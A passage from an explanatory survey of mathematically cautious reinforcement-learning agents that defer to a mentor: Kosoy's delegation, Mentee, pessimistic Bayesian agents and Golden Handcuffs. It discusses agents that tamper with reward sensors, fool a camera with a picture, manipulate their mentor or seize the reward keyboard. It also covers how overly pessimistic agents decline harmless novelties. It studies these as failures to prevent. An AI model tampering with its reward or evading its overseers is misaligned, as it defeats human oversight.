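The requirement that the mentor never takes an unsafe action is much harder to meet. A single mistake can lead to harm long after the step on which it happens. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing permanent harm, and the mentor takes it once by mistake without causing any. Under the true hypothesis, a sane mentor would never have taken that action, so the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of zero. If another hypothesis remains under which the action is both safe and best, the agent may start taking it regularly. After taking it a hundred times, the agent has only a 37% chance of having avoided permanent harm.

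The mentor must also be sane in every state, including states it would never have reached alone. If an agent half-builds a nuclear reactor and then delegates, a mentor who knows nothing about reactors may well choose an unsafe action. One proposed remedy is for the mentor to keep a written diary of its reasoning, which the agent would have to continue whenever it acts, so that the mentor would find an explanation when it took over. This remedy would need a further theorem, because the existing ones assume the mentor is sane.

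Kosoy acknowledges that the condition is unrealistic for humans and that it rules out using the agent to prevent a catastrophe its mentor could not prevent.

### Corrupted rewards and advice

A different problem arises if the agent can reach a state where its reward signal or mentor is no longer reliable, for example by tampering with a sensor or manipulating the mentor. Kosoy calls such states corrupt and assumes nothing about the mentor's behaviour in them.

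The mentor must be sane in the uncorrupted states, which include the starting state, and must never take an action that could lead out of them. At least one nearly optimal action must also be certain not to lead out of them. Hypotheses may differ on which states are corrupt, but any two under which the present situation is uncorrupted must assign it the same reward.

The proof replaces all the corrupt states with a single permanent state whose reward is zero. This makes corruption another trap, so the earlier theorem applies with regret of the same order, (1 − γ)^(1/4). The agent loses very little by treating every corrupt state as worthless, because it can act nearly optimally without entering one.

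A warehouse robot might get its reward from a camera that counts parcels on a shelf. The robot could hold a picture of a full shelf in front of the camera. Under one hypothesis, this reward is genuine, holding up the picture is the best action, and the mentor does it one time in ten. Under another, the picture corrupts the reward signal and the mentor never holds it up. The robot has to delegate before trying the picture. If the mentor never holds it up, the first hypothesis falls below a 1% threshold after 44 delegations, as in the earlier calculation, and the robot gives up the idea.

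The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was an associate, summarised these results in *New paper* (2019), its announcement of the 2019 paper. MIRI wrote that, under certain assumptions, the agent will never have its reward or advice channel corrupted, and that the protection against traps also covers harmful changes to the agent's own program. "Never" is too strong, because the agent may discard the true hypothesis. The theorem also assumes that the mentor will not lead the agent into a corrupt state, so it gives no independent reason to believe this.

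Further results drop the requirement that the mentor can avert every catastrophe. They divide the uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones. In a dangerous state, disaster may occur at any step until someone removes the threat. The mentor is allowed to lose some long-run value in these states, so it no longer has to know the quickest way out of them. MIRI notes that the agent can then avert catastrophes that its mentor could not avert alone.

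In one example, entering a code of n binary digits removes the threat. The mentor recognises the right code but types at random, so it needs on the order of 2ⁿ steps to find it. The agent can enter candidates from a fixed list and let the mentor decide whether to confirm each one. If the chance of disaster is 1/n⁵ per step, then for n = 30 a disaster happens about once in 24 million steps, while finding the code by random typing takes around a billion. As n grows, the mentor alone becomes almost certain to suffer the disaster, while the agent's risk goes to zero. The mentor must still be able to recognise a good plan and be safe once the threat has gone.

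### Computation and missing hypotheses

Kosoy's 2023 research overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, still lists traps as an open problem, partly for computational reasons. In a world with traps, approximating the policy that is best on average over the agent's hypotheses is NP-hard, even with only a few deterministic hypotheses. The delegating agent avoids this calculation by planning for one drawn hypothesis at a time and leaving risky disagreements between hypotheses to the mentor. This is practical for a short list of small worlds, but the agent still has to check every surviving hypothesis at every step.

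The overview also argues that a realistic agent cannot assume its list of hypotheses includes the true one, because the hypotheses have to be simple enough to compute with. This undermines the safety argument, which depends on the true hypothesis being able to block any action. If the true hypothesis is missing, every surviving hypothesis could imply that the mentor might take an action that the real mentor would always avoid.

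The agent's observations may also contradict every hypothesis it has left. Kosoy's algorithm may then do anything, for instance return to equal probabilities, because the theorem already counts this case as a failure. In practice, handing control to the mentor would be safer.

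## A Bayesian agent that plans for the worst plausible world

A short list of small worlds keeps delegation practical, but the real world may not be on it. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter instead let the agent consider every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate, including environments that never return to the same state and ones that depend on their entire history. There are infinitely many of these, but they can form a numbered list, so each can have a prior probability above zero.

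### Why an optimal learner tries everything

It is dangerous to require that a learner be guaranteed to become optimal in every one of these environments. This is true even in the opening section's weak sense of "optimal", which compares the agent only with what is still attainable from its current situation.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that in any recurring situation that a program can recognise, the agent will carry out infinitely often any plan that a program can carry out over a fixed number of steps. If the agent carried out such a plan only five times, its experience would be the same in another environment that behaves exactly like the real one up to the sixth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent has to become optimal in that environment too, but it would pass up a permanent maximum reward there every time the situation recurred. This contradicts its optimality,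 so it must make a sixth attempt, and by the same argument a seventh, and so on.

The proof assumes that rewards in the real environment do not stay near the maximum forever, because an agent already getting such rewards could stop exploring. Existing agents with this kind of optimality, including Thompson sampling, try everything even where the assumption fails.

One of the plans may be fatal. If trying that plan destroys the agent 1% of the time, the agent has about 1 chance in 23,000 of surviving 1,000 attempts. It can avoid destruction in the long run only if the opportunity stops recurring. So, with probability one, every event either happens or goes permanently out of the agent's reach. When the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the second outcome incapacitation, since a capable agent in the physical world would have to lose most of its powers before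 it could find no way to destroy itself. A slightly weaker theorem covers agents, such as Thompson sampling, for which only the average gap goes to zero.

An agent that maximises expected reward under its posterior avoids this fate because it may stop exploring. In one example, a familiar action always pays 1/2. An untried action either never pays or pays 1 from some unknown step onwards, and the agent initially gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the new action at the first step is worth 0.5875, which beats 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it never pays rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up for good, even though the action may later start paying 1.

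### Leaving exploration to the mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter therefore propose a lower target of doing at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, has one prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. When it acts alone, it maximises expected reward under its posterior. The mentor chooses the action on exploratory steps, so Mentee never explores by itself.

Mentee decides whether to defer by working out how much it expects to learn. For a stretch of m steps under the mentor's control, it calculates the expected change in its beliefs, measured as the divergence between its later and its present posterior. It then defers with probability

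Σₘ Σₖ 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min(1, ηVₘ,ₖ/m),

where k runs from 0 to m − 1, Vₘ,ₖ is the expected gain over m steps as calculated k steps ago, and η sets how readily the agent asks. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a probability. The older values of V are there because the mentor may need several consecutive steps to reveal anything. A stretch that looked informative at its start keeps the probability of deferring up until the stretch is over.

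Both priors have finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. By then it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would get. If its own policy got less, it would switch, so in the limit its value is at least the mentor's.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell was a trap with probability 0.2. A trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three agents that explored for themselves. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

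However, nothing protects Mentee when it acts alone. If it generalises badly from what it has seen, it may expect a high reward from an action that would destroy it. It decides whether to ask for help based on how much the mentor could teach it, not on how dangerous its own plan is. Its inventors acknowledge this gap.

### The worst of the likely worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* closes the gap by changing how the agent plans. At each step, the agent ranks its world-models, which are its hypotheses about the environment, by posterior probability. It takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a chosen share β and ignores the rest. It then works out the value of each policy in every model it has kept. The lowest of these is the policy's pessimistic value, and the agent adopts the policy for which it is highest:

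π^β = argmax over π of min over ν in M^β of V(π, ν).

Here M^β is the set of models the agent keeps, and V(π, ν) is the normalized discounted reward, between 0 and 1, that policy π is expected to earn in world ν from the present history onwards.

Suppose an agent can take a familiar road, worth 0.6, or an untried shortcut. It gives probability 0.90 to a world where the shortcut is worth 1, 0.07 to one where it is worth 0.8, and 0.03 to one where it is fatal and worth 0. The shortcut is worth 0.956 on average, so Mentee would take it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 would too, because the first two worlds cover 0.97 of its beliefs and the shortcut is worth at least 0.8 in both. At β = 0.98 the agent has to include the fatal world, so the pessimistic value of the shortcut drops to 0 and the agent stays on the road.

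Left to itself, that agent would never find out about the shortcut, so it needs a rule for calling the mentor. It goes through these steps each time it has to act:

1. It computes Y, the highest pessimistic value that any policy has.
2. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their posterior probabilities. A mentor-model is a hypothesis about the mentor's policy, and the agent updates its beliefs about these only on steps where the mentor acts.
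3. It computes X, the value of following the drawn mentor-model in the drawn world.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2, and defers if X is greater than Y + Z.
5. It also defers whenever Y is 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition.

In the example with β = 0.98, Y is 0.6. Suppose the agent thinks the mentor is equally likely to always take the shortcut or always take the road. With probability 0.45, it draws the best world together with a mentor who takes the shortcut. X is then 1, and Z is small enough to trigger a query one time in five. With the smaller contribution from the second world included, the agent asks on about 9% of steps. It learns from one answer which route the mentor prefers. If the mentor takes the shortcut unharmed, the agent drops the fatal world and uses the shortcut from then on. If the mentor takes the road, the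 agent stops asking because it no longer expects to gain anything by it.

The noise Z can be arbitrarily small, so any lasting advantage of the mentor leaves some chance of a query. Z is also always positive, so queries eventually stop once the advantage has gone.

The zero condition applies to the two-world problem when both worlds are equally likely. With β = 0.6, the agent must keep both worlds. Each action is fatal in one of them, so every policy has a pessimistic value of 0, and the agent asks for help. If β were 0.4, the agent would keep only one world, treat it as certain, and die half the time without asking.

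### What the agent earns in the long run

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability one, the agent's value in the limit is at least the mentor's and the agent's probability of deferring goes to zero. They assume that the true environment is among the world-models, that the mentor's policy is among the mentor-models, and that every reward the agent actually receives is above some fixed positive number. The last assumption ensures that the zero condition stops occurring. Unlike Kosoy, they do not need to assume that the mentor is sane, or even competent, for these two results.

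As evidence accumulates, each world-model either loses all its probability or comes to predict the consequences of the agent's own behaviour correctly. Eventually the agent keeps only models that predict these consequences correctly, so even its pessimistic estimate of its own policy is accurate. Now suppose the mentor's policy would repeatedly earn noticeably more. The true world-model and the true mentor-model both retain some probability, so the agent keeps sampling them together, finding that X exceeds Y, and deferring, sometimes for many steps in a row. By deferring, it learns the consequences of the mentor's policy. The pessimistic value of following that policy for a while must then exceed that of the agent's current policy, which is impossible because the agent always picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

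Neither result gives a rate, so the agent may defer at nearly every step for the first billion steps. The number of queries also need not be finite, even though the probability of asking goes to zero. If that probability fell as 1/t, the agent would ask about 14 times in the first million steps and never stop entirely. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that, under a prior over all computable worlds, confidence that every future reward will be acceptable can grow more slowly than any computable function. Their paper presents a simpler successor that does have rates.

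Both values in the comparison also start from the agent's own history, so the guarantee holds even for an agent in a trap, and proving safety requires a separate theorem.

### The copy that pays nothing after a disaster

The safety theorem is about events. An event E is a set of histories, each ending with an action, and it happens when the agent's history enters the set. Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead" in a February 2020 forum post, also titled *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The event only has to be detectable by a program of limited complexity, so nobody has to write down its definition or be able to recognise it.

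Write μ for the true environment and w(μ) for its prior probability. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E w(μ)),

the agent never, in its whole unlimited lifetime, takes the action that makes E happen for the first time. If E ever happens, it first happens on a step where the mentor chose the action. They call this "respecting precedent".

The key to the proof is a false hypothesis about the environment, μ_E, which behaves identically to the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant c_E is the prior probability of μ_E divided by that of the true environment.

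As long as E has not happened, μ and μ_E give the same probability to everything the agent observes. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their probabilities by the same factor at every step, and their ratio remains c_E. This means the agent cannot rule out the copy without causing E.

Next, suppose the copy's posterior probability is greater than 1 − β. The agent must then include the copy in the set of models it plans for, because all the other models together have a probability below β. In the copy, any policy that causes E on the next step has a value of 0, so its pessimistic value is also 0. The agent therefore does not cause E, because it prefers any policy with a positive pessimistic value, and if there is none, the zero condition applies and the mentor acts.

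The last step is to check that the copy's probability stays above 1 − β. Since the ratio is fixed, this can fail only if the probability of the truth falls too far. Misleading evidence can lower it for a time, but is unlikely to lower it by much. Cohen and Hutter use Doob's inequality, a standard result, to show that the posterior probability of the truth has at most a 1/c chance of ever falling to w(μ)/c or below. Similarly, a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying a stake by 100. Setting c to c_E w(μ)/(1 − β) gives the theorem.

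The construction mirrors the one behind the theorem on trying everything. There, an agent that has to become optimal in every environment makes one more attempt because it cannot ignore the copy of the world that the attempt would turn into heaven. Here, the attempt would turn the copy into hell, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent refrains.

Realizability is therefore not enough. If the agent's list contained only the true environment, the agent would know exactly how the world works and would cause E whenever that earned more reward. The list must also contain the false copy for every event the designers might care about. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can run within given limits on time and memory. The copy runs the true environment and tests at each step whether E has happened, so it is on the list if the limits leave room for both. For example,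 if the list contains all polynomial-time environments, the theorem covers every event that a program can detect in polynomial time. Any other list that contained the copies would also work.

One corollary is that if a program within the limits could identify the actions the mentor would never take, the probability that the agent ever takes one goes to zero as β approaches 1. Another is that, in the agent's pessimistic calculations, causing an unprecedented event is very probably never useful for any further goal, so the agent has no reason to work towards one. A more familiar way to stop an agent doing what its mentor wouldn't is to penalise it for straying from the mentor's policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, find this unreliable when the penalty relies on only a Bayesian prediction of that policy.

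The mentor only has to be someone who would not carry out a dangerous plan, perhaps because the plan is too complicated for anyone to find by accident. An overseer who watches an agent and blocks its mistakes has a harder job, because they must recognise a dangerous plan in time.

### How much pessimism the bound requires

Take w(μ) = 0.01 and c_E = 2⁻¹⁰, which is roughly what a prior favouring simple hypotheses would give if describing E took ten extra bits. For a failure probability of at most 1%, the bound requires

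1 − β = 0.01 × 2⁻¹⁰ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻⁷.

The agent must plan for a set of worlds that together cover 99.99999% of its beliefs. By Doob's inequality, the probability it assigns to the true world has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 0.0001. Even at that level, the copy, which is about a thousandth as probable as the true world, stays just inside the set.

Ten bits can single out one of 1,024 possibilities, and the events people fear most would surely take far more bits to describe. Each extra bit makes the requirement twice as strict.

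| Extra bits to describe E | 1 − β if w(μ) = 0.01 | 1 − β if w(μ) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³⁵ | 4 × 10⁻³³ |

For a prior over all computable worlds, w(μ) would be tiny. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could act for the first N steps, and the agent could then take the resulting posterior as its prior, which might make w(μ) quite large. But experience does not change the ratio c_E, so even an agent nearly certain of the truth would need the extreme values in the lower rows. The probabilities of all the copies also cannot sum to more than 1, so at most about 100,000 distinct events can have copies as probable as the one in the worked example.

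Cohen and Hutter suspect that much less pessimism would be enough to prevent one danger. An agent whose operators enter its rewards on a keyboard might consider two explanations of where reward comes from: the operators' satisfaction, or whichever keys are pressed. If the second is right, the agent could get more reward by seizing the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain from trying this because it would learn which explanation is right. A pessimistic agent that includes both explanations can value the plan no more highly than the first explanation implies, and that value is low because seizing the keyboard would not satisfy the operators. Both explanations should be fairly probable, so β need not be anywhere near 1 − 10⁻⁷. Cohen and Hutter offer this argument as motivation for their approach and don't claim to have proved it.

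### Telling the agent from its mentor

Cohen and Hutter asked whether an agent becomes indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1, and found a counterexample. In it, the agent chooses heads or tails at each step. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, so its average reward is 3/4.

Whatever β is, the agent's value must in the limit be at least 3/4 at every step, including steps on which it picks tails. If it alternated between heads and tails, its value just before a tails would be too low (0.737 with a discount factor of 0.9), because the better reward would come one step later and count for less. So the agent has to make up for each tails with extra heads soon afterwards, and Cohen and Hutter prove that its long-run share of heads stays strictly above one half.

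An observer starts with even odds between a fair coin and one slightly biased towards heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the bias. With the agent in charge, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually. The difference is welcome here because heads is plainly better and the mentor was wasting half the tosses.

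But the observer's verdict is also an event that a simple program can detect, so the safety theorem applies to it. For β close to 1, the verdict very probably first occurs on a step where the mentor chose. This does not violate the theorem, even though the agent's surplus of heads made the verdict inevitable. An agent could similarly bring about a situation in which some ordinary action by the mentor is the last one needed for a catastrophe. Cohen partly anticipates this in the post. Taking an action that will eventually cause E with probability at least p is also an event, and the theorem forbids it too, but only if the event is simple enough for the list to include its copy. It may not be, because predicting consequences can be much harder than detecting them.

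The protection also ends after the event first occurs. If the mentor presses a dangerous button once and nothing terrible follows, the agent discards the copy that wrongly predicted disaster. It can then press the button as often as seems best under its remaining models.

### Harmless novelties

The proof does not depend on whether E is good or bad. A pessimistic agent that has never seen its mentor open a window will be reluctant to open one, and just as reluctant to try a new cure. Worse, the simplest events have the most probable copies, so any β high enough to guard against a catastrophe that takes 100 bits to describe also includes the copies for a vast number of trivial novelties that take 20.

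The agent can't avoid some new events. A simple example is the step counter reaching a million. In the copy for that event, reward then stops no matter what the agent does, so if the agent includes the copy, it must defer to the mentor at step one million. Reward doesn't stop, so the copy is ruled out and the agent carries on until the next round number.

In the post, Cohen conceded that it was unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. Rohin Shah, commenting there, doubted that any value-neutral method can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques.

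The long-run theorem is one reply to the worry that pessimism will permanently cripple the agent. For any fixed β below 1, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. But an agent that copied the mentor would meet the same guarantee, and because the theorem includes no rate, nobody knows how many years the agent would spend deferring first.

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal reason to expect the agent to outdo people. A 99% pessimistic agent should act on any regularity that its observations support with more than 99% confidence, and people very often fail to notice such regularities. But the worked example required β = 0.9999999. Regularities that certain are rarer, and it is much less clear how many of them people overlook.

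Cohen returned to the problem in a later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, with the example of an agent that worries whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. One suggestion is to be pessimistic only about selected questions. Given a set of true and false statements to learn from, an agent could assume the worst about whether it is lying and remain neutral about ferries. This would restrict the agent much less, but someone would have to name the danger and collect the examples, and the original theorem was attractive largely because it required neither. Another suggestion is to find ways to make the undesirable hypotheses more complex, so that a lower β excludes the far-fetched ones.

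The post adds that too much pessimism would be a graceful failure, because the agent would just do nothing useful. This is true when waiting is safe or a mentor is available. A pessimistic pilot whose mentor is asleep can neither wait safely nor ask for help.

### Cheaper versions

Cohen and Hutter describe an algorithm that approximates their agent to any desired accuracy, but it requires far too much computation to be practical. It enumerates every possible future up to a planning horizon, which is 459 steps for a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01. With two actions, two possible rewards and nothing else to observe, there are 4⁴⁵⁹ futures, or about 10²⁷⁶. The algorithm must also compute the posterior probabilities of enough world-models to cover a share β of the agent's beliefs.

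*Safety cases for Pessimism* sets out Cohen's proposal for a practical version, a training procedure that replaces the minimum over world-models with an adversary. The adversary is a learned world-model that has to fit past observations and rewards nearly as well as the best available model. Within that limit, training pushes it to predict low rewards for the agent. The agent then practises inside the adversary's world, where it can try novel actions without harm. β corresponds to how much worse than the best model the adversary is allowed to fit the data. The safety argument now depends on training finding the damaging hypothesis whenever one exists. The exact calculation would guarantee this, but a trained adversary might not.

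In 2021, a team at AI Safety Camp, an online research programme, built a different approximation with Cohen's guidance that uses no world-models. For each action in each state, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the action's long-run reward and judges the action by a low quantile of that distribution, one that the true reward probably exceeds. The team tested the agent on a small grid surrounded by cliffs, where stepping over the edge meant zero reward forever. The mentor moved at random but never stepped off. The agent learned to outperform the mentor and eventually stopped asking for help, without ever falling.

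The theorems predict this behaviour, but they are not needed in a world this simple. Cohen and Hutter remark that a weak agent in a simple environment may be safe if it only repeats actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. A world where states do not recur is a harder test, and the team planned to move on to balancing a pole, using neural networks to estimate the quantiles.

Whatever the approximation, the agent needs a reliable measure of its own uncertainty that takes a reasonable amount of computation. Cohen's doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), which also develops an imitator without rewards, presents a faster way to compute Gaussian processes. These are a standard method of prediction that attaches an error estimate to each answer. The usual computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points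 n, while Cohen's version takes time proportional to n log n. For 10,000 points, ignoring constants, this reduces a trillion operations to little more than a hundred thousand. Cohen's version also did significantly better than earlier fast methods on standard prediction tasks. However, those tasks measure accuracy on typical data, whereas the safety theorem depends on hypotheses with a probability of one in ten million.

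## An agent taught to expect high rewards and fear novelty

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* judges each plan by the worst world it still finds likely. Golden Handcuffs, the successor that Ebtekar and Cohen presented in April 2026, averages over all its worlds like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Its caution comes from a distorted belief about reward. The rewards it receives lie between 0 and 1, but its prior includes worlds where the reward can fall to −L, where L is a large number the designers choose.

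Suppose L is a million and the agent has earned 0.8 per step for a long time. An untried plan would probably earn 1 per step. The agent can gain at most 0.2 from the plan and might lose a million, so the plan is worth trying only if the chance that it leads to −L forever is below about two in ten million. After a long run of good rewards, the agent is confident about familiar behaviour but has learned much less about anything it has never done. The name "golden handcuffs" refers to pay so generous that an employee can't afford to leave.

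### When a mentor takes over

By default, the agent follows an optimizing policy, which takes the action with the highest expected value. Value is the normalized discounted reward, which now ranges from −L to 1. The agent also has one or more mentors.

A safety override gives a mentor control whenever the best available policy has a predicted value of −1 or lower. Since real rewards are never negative, the agent can make such a prediction only if it assigns enough probability to a disaster it has never seen. If L is a million, a two-in-a-million chance of getting −L forever lowers the value of an otherwise perfect plan to −1. One dangerous plan isn't enough to trigger the override, because the agent can choose a familiar alternative worth 0.8.

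The agent explores only through its mentors. At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), it picks a mentor at random and lets that mentor act for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. These stretches, called rollouts, grow longer over time because some benefits of a mentor's policy appear late. At the millionth step, rewards beyond the end of a rollout count for about a tenth of their full weight, and that fraction keeps shrinking.

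The table shows what this schedule means for γ = 0.99, leaving the safety override aside.

| Step | Chance of starting a rollout | Length of a rollout | Share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 1 in 100 | 230 | 70% |
| One billion | 1 in 1,000 | 345 | 26% |
| One trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 461 | 4% |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 in 100,000 | 576 | 0.6% |

At one step per second, the share of steps that mentors control drops below half after about nine months, but it is still 26% after 32 years and takes about 32,000 years to reach 4%. It would fall much faster with a shorter horizon, reaching about 19% around the millionth step if γ = 0.9.

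### How well the agent performs

Regret compares the agent with the best mentor, meaning whichever one would earn the most reward from the agent's present situation. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for any fixed margin, the agent falls short of this mentor by that margin on only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, in expectation. The expected number of exploratory queries is at most T^(2/3) ln T/(4(1 − γ)). They assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses and never gives a negative reward. The mentors don't have to be competent, but if they are all poor, the agent can match the best of them without doing well.

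The exponent comes from a tradeoff in how often rollouts start. If they start with probability η, they take up time in proportion to Tη. With rarer rollouts, the agent learns less about where each mentor's policy leads, and the resulting loss grows as 1/η². Choosing η = T^(−1/3) makes both quantities grow as T^(2/3).

In 2020, Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for agents in such general environments, except bounds on how well an agent predicts the results of its own behaviour. A rate is therefore an advance. But as with the 2020 agent, the guarantee holds even for an agent in a trap, so protection against traps has to come from the safety theorem.

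### Measuring how novel a moment is

The safety theorem needs a measure of how simple an event is, and Ebtekar and Cohen use program length. Their agent considers every environment that a program can simulate and gives each a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of its program in bits.

Hutter's AIXI is an agent that simply maximises expected reward under such a prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent earns more on average when simpler environments count for more, though AIXI does not earn the most in every environment. Golden Handcuffs uses AIXI, with the wider range of rewards, as its optimizing policy.

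An event E also has a complexity, K(E), which is the length of the shortest program that can decide, for any history, whether E holds. The program for "the robot is outside the building" might need few bits if the robot's observations include its coordinates, but many if they are raw camera images.

The stopping complexity of a moment in the agent's life is the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that moment. Vovk and Pavlovic (2016) introduced the idea in *Universal probability-free prediction* while studying scientific laws. They represented each law by the observations that would refute it, so a program for a law reads the data and halts at the first violation.

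In *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017) explain the idea with directions for a driver on a long road. Telling the driver to take exit number N requires about log N bits. "The first exit after the first bridge" stays short however far away the bridge is. "The last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver cannot yet know that the bridge comes next.

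The moment a robot first leaves its building has a short description, even after a billion steps indoors, so its stopping complexity is low. Most moments during routine work can be identified only by their step number, so their stopping complexity is high. Low stopping complexity therefore indicates novelty. It is also rare, since Andreev and colleagues show that any one history contains fewer than 2ⁿ moments with a complexity below n.

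### Why the agent is never the first

Suppose the robot has never left the building and the optimizing policy is evaluating a step through the door. Some of the agent's hypotheses are programs in which one part simulates an ordinary world and another reads the history and halts the first time the robot goes outside. After that, the reward is −L forever.

As with the false copy in the 2020 proof, no evidence gathered indoors can count against such a hypothesis in particular. Every world the agent considers has a version like this. The agent therefore gives these versions, taken together, at least a fixed share of its total belief, about 2^(−K(E)) up to a constant, whatever it has observed.

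Stepping outside is then worth −L to the robot with this probability and at most 1 otherwise. When L is large enough, the average is −1 or lower. The optimizing policy acts only when its best option is worth more than −1, so it never chooses to step outside. If every option is worth −1 or less, a mentor acts.

Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), the optimizing policy never triggers E before a mentor does. The constant C depends on the programming language that defines the prior, but not on the event or the environment. The guarantee for the 2020 agent held only with high probability, and the pessimism it required depended on the prior weight of the true environment. The new bound does not depend on that weight because every world, not just the true one, has doomed copies. The 2020 theorem also covered only events that a program could detect within fixed time and memory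 limits, whereas here E can be any event that a program can decide.

The protection also fades gradually, whereas the earlier agent could lose it after a single occurrence, such as one lucky press of a dangerous button. The optimizing policy may bring about E for the nth time only if n log²(n + 1) exceeds L·2^(−K(E)−C), with the logarithm in base 2. For a 10-bit event and L = 2²⁰, ignoring C, the event must happen 37 times on the mentors' steps before the optimizing policy may cause it.

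A mentor also takes control immediately after a simple event that the agent did not cause, such as a sensor failure, because that moment has low stopping complexity. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the mentor could then take any precaution, including shutting the agent down. Moments soon after the event also have short descriptions, such as "five steps after the first sensor failure", so in the 10-bit example the mentor stays in control for several dozen steps.

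### What the safety override costs

When a predicted negative reward doesn't come, the hypotheses that predicted it lose weight. If the agent keeps predicting negative rewards for the next step and they never come, the probabilities it gave them add up to at most ln(1/w_μ) in expectation, where w_μ is the prior weight of the true environment. For a 100-bit environment, the bound is 69.3.

Predicting a value of −1 requires a probability of disaster of at least 1/L, so each safety query uses up at least that much of the 69.3. With L = 2²⁰, this would allow about 73 million queries. But the agent may expect the disaster later, and the same fear can then trigger the override at many steps in a row, which adds a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The expected number of safety queries is therefore at most

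L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w_μ).

For a 20-bit event, γ = 0.99 and a 100-bit environment, the bound is about 7 billion queries, leaving out C. A mentor answering one query per second would need 230 years. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the bound, so a 30-bit event gives 7 trillion. A C of only ten bits would have the same effect, and Ebtekar and Cohen do not calculate C.

The environment's complexity matters much less. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 bits multiplies the bound by 10, whereas in the 2020 theorem the same increase would have made the required pessimism 2⁹⁰⁰ times stricter.

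Seven billion is a ceiling and may be far above what an agent would need, because the bound has to hold for every environment of that complexity and for any behaviour by the agent. The bound also does not grow with T, so over a trillion steps, 7 billion queries would be less than one per hundred steps.

The safety theorem also implies a lower bound. "A step has happened" is an extremely simple event, so the rule for repeated events applies to the step counter. With L = 2²⁰ and the constants left out, the optimizing policy cannot act for about the first 6,500 steps. The gap between 6,500 and 7 billion is too wide for the theorems to settle whether the agent would be practical.

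A large L also weakens the performance guarantee, because the bound on the agent's shortfall contains L². In the same example with a single mentor, the bound exceeds the largest possible shortfall, that of an agent that earns nothing while its mentor earns the maximum, until about 3 × 10⁴³ steps have passed. This too is only an upper bound, but it means no guarantee on a human timescale combines good performance with protection against even a 20-bit event.

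### Novelties the agent gives up

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that if no mentor can achieve an outcome because it requires superhuman performance, the agent may be unable to achieve it either. For example, "a score above 1,000" is a simple event. If no mentor has ever scored that high, a sufficiently large L prevents the optimizing policy from doing so.

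The agent can still outperform its mentors by combining familiar actions better than they do, as long as the improvement is not a simple new event. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show they are safe. Much of the problem then becomes obtaining such mentors, since somebody would first have to build a superhuman policy and prove it safe.

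The paper leaves the choice of L to experiments. As with β in the 2020 agent, any value high enough to guard against complicated catastrophes also blocks a vast number of simple, harmless novelties.

### Mentors who inherit someone else's situation

The safety theorem restricts only the optimizing policy, so its usefulness depends on the mentors never causing the catastrophe themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers must study how feasible this is when each mentor takes over after other policies have acted.

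Suppose two people mentor a warehouse robot. One stacks crates up to the ceiling but always drives slowly. The other drives fast but never stacks anything above shoulder height. Each is safe alone. But if the fast driver takes over after the slow driver has stacked crates to the ceiling, the robot may knock down a stack and injure someone. The accident first happens on a step where a mentor is in control, so the theorem still holds even though someone is hurt.

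The optimizing policy can create the same problem by reaching a situation through familiar steps that no mentor would have combined. Kosoy's theorem avoids this by assuming that the mentor is safe in every uncorrupted state, however the agent got there. Golden Handcuffs requires a similar assumption for any catastrophe its designers care about. Its schedule makes that assumption harder to satisfy, because rollouts begin at random, possibly in the middle of a delicate manoeuvre, and end after a set number of steps whether or not the mentor has finished.

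A practical system could warn mentors before each rollout, or let them finish what they had started. The theorems might still hold if the warning were part of the environment, but letting mentors extend their turns would require a new count of queries.

### Successors without the restraint

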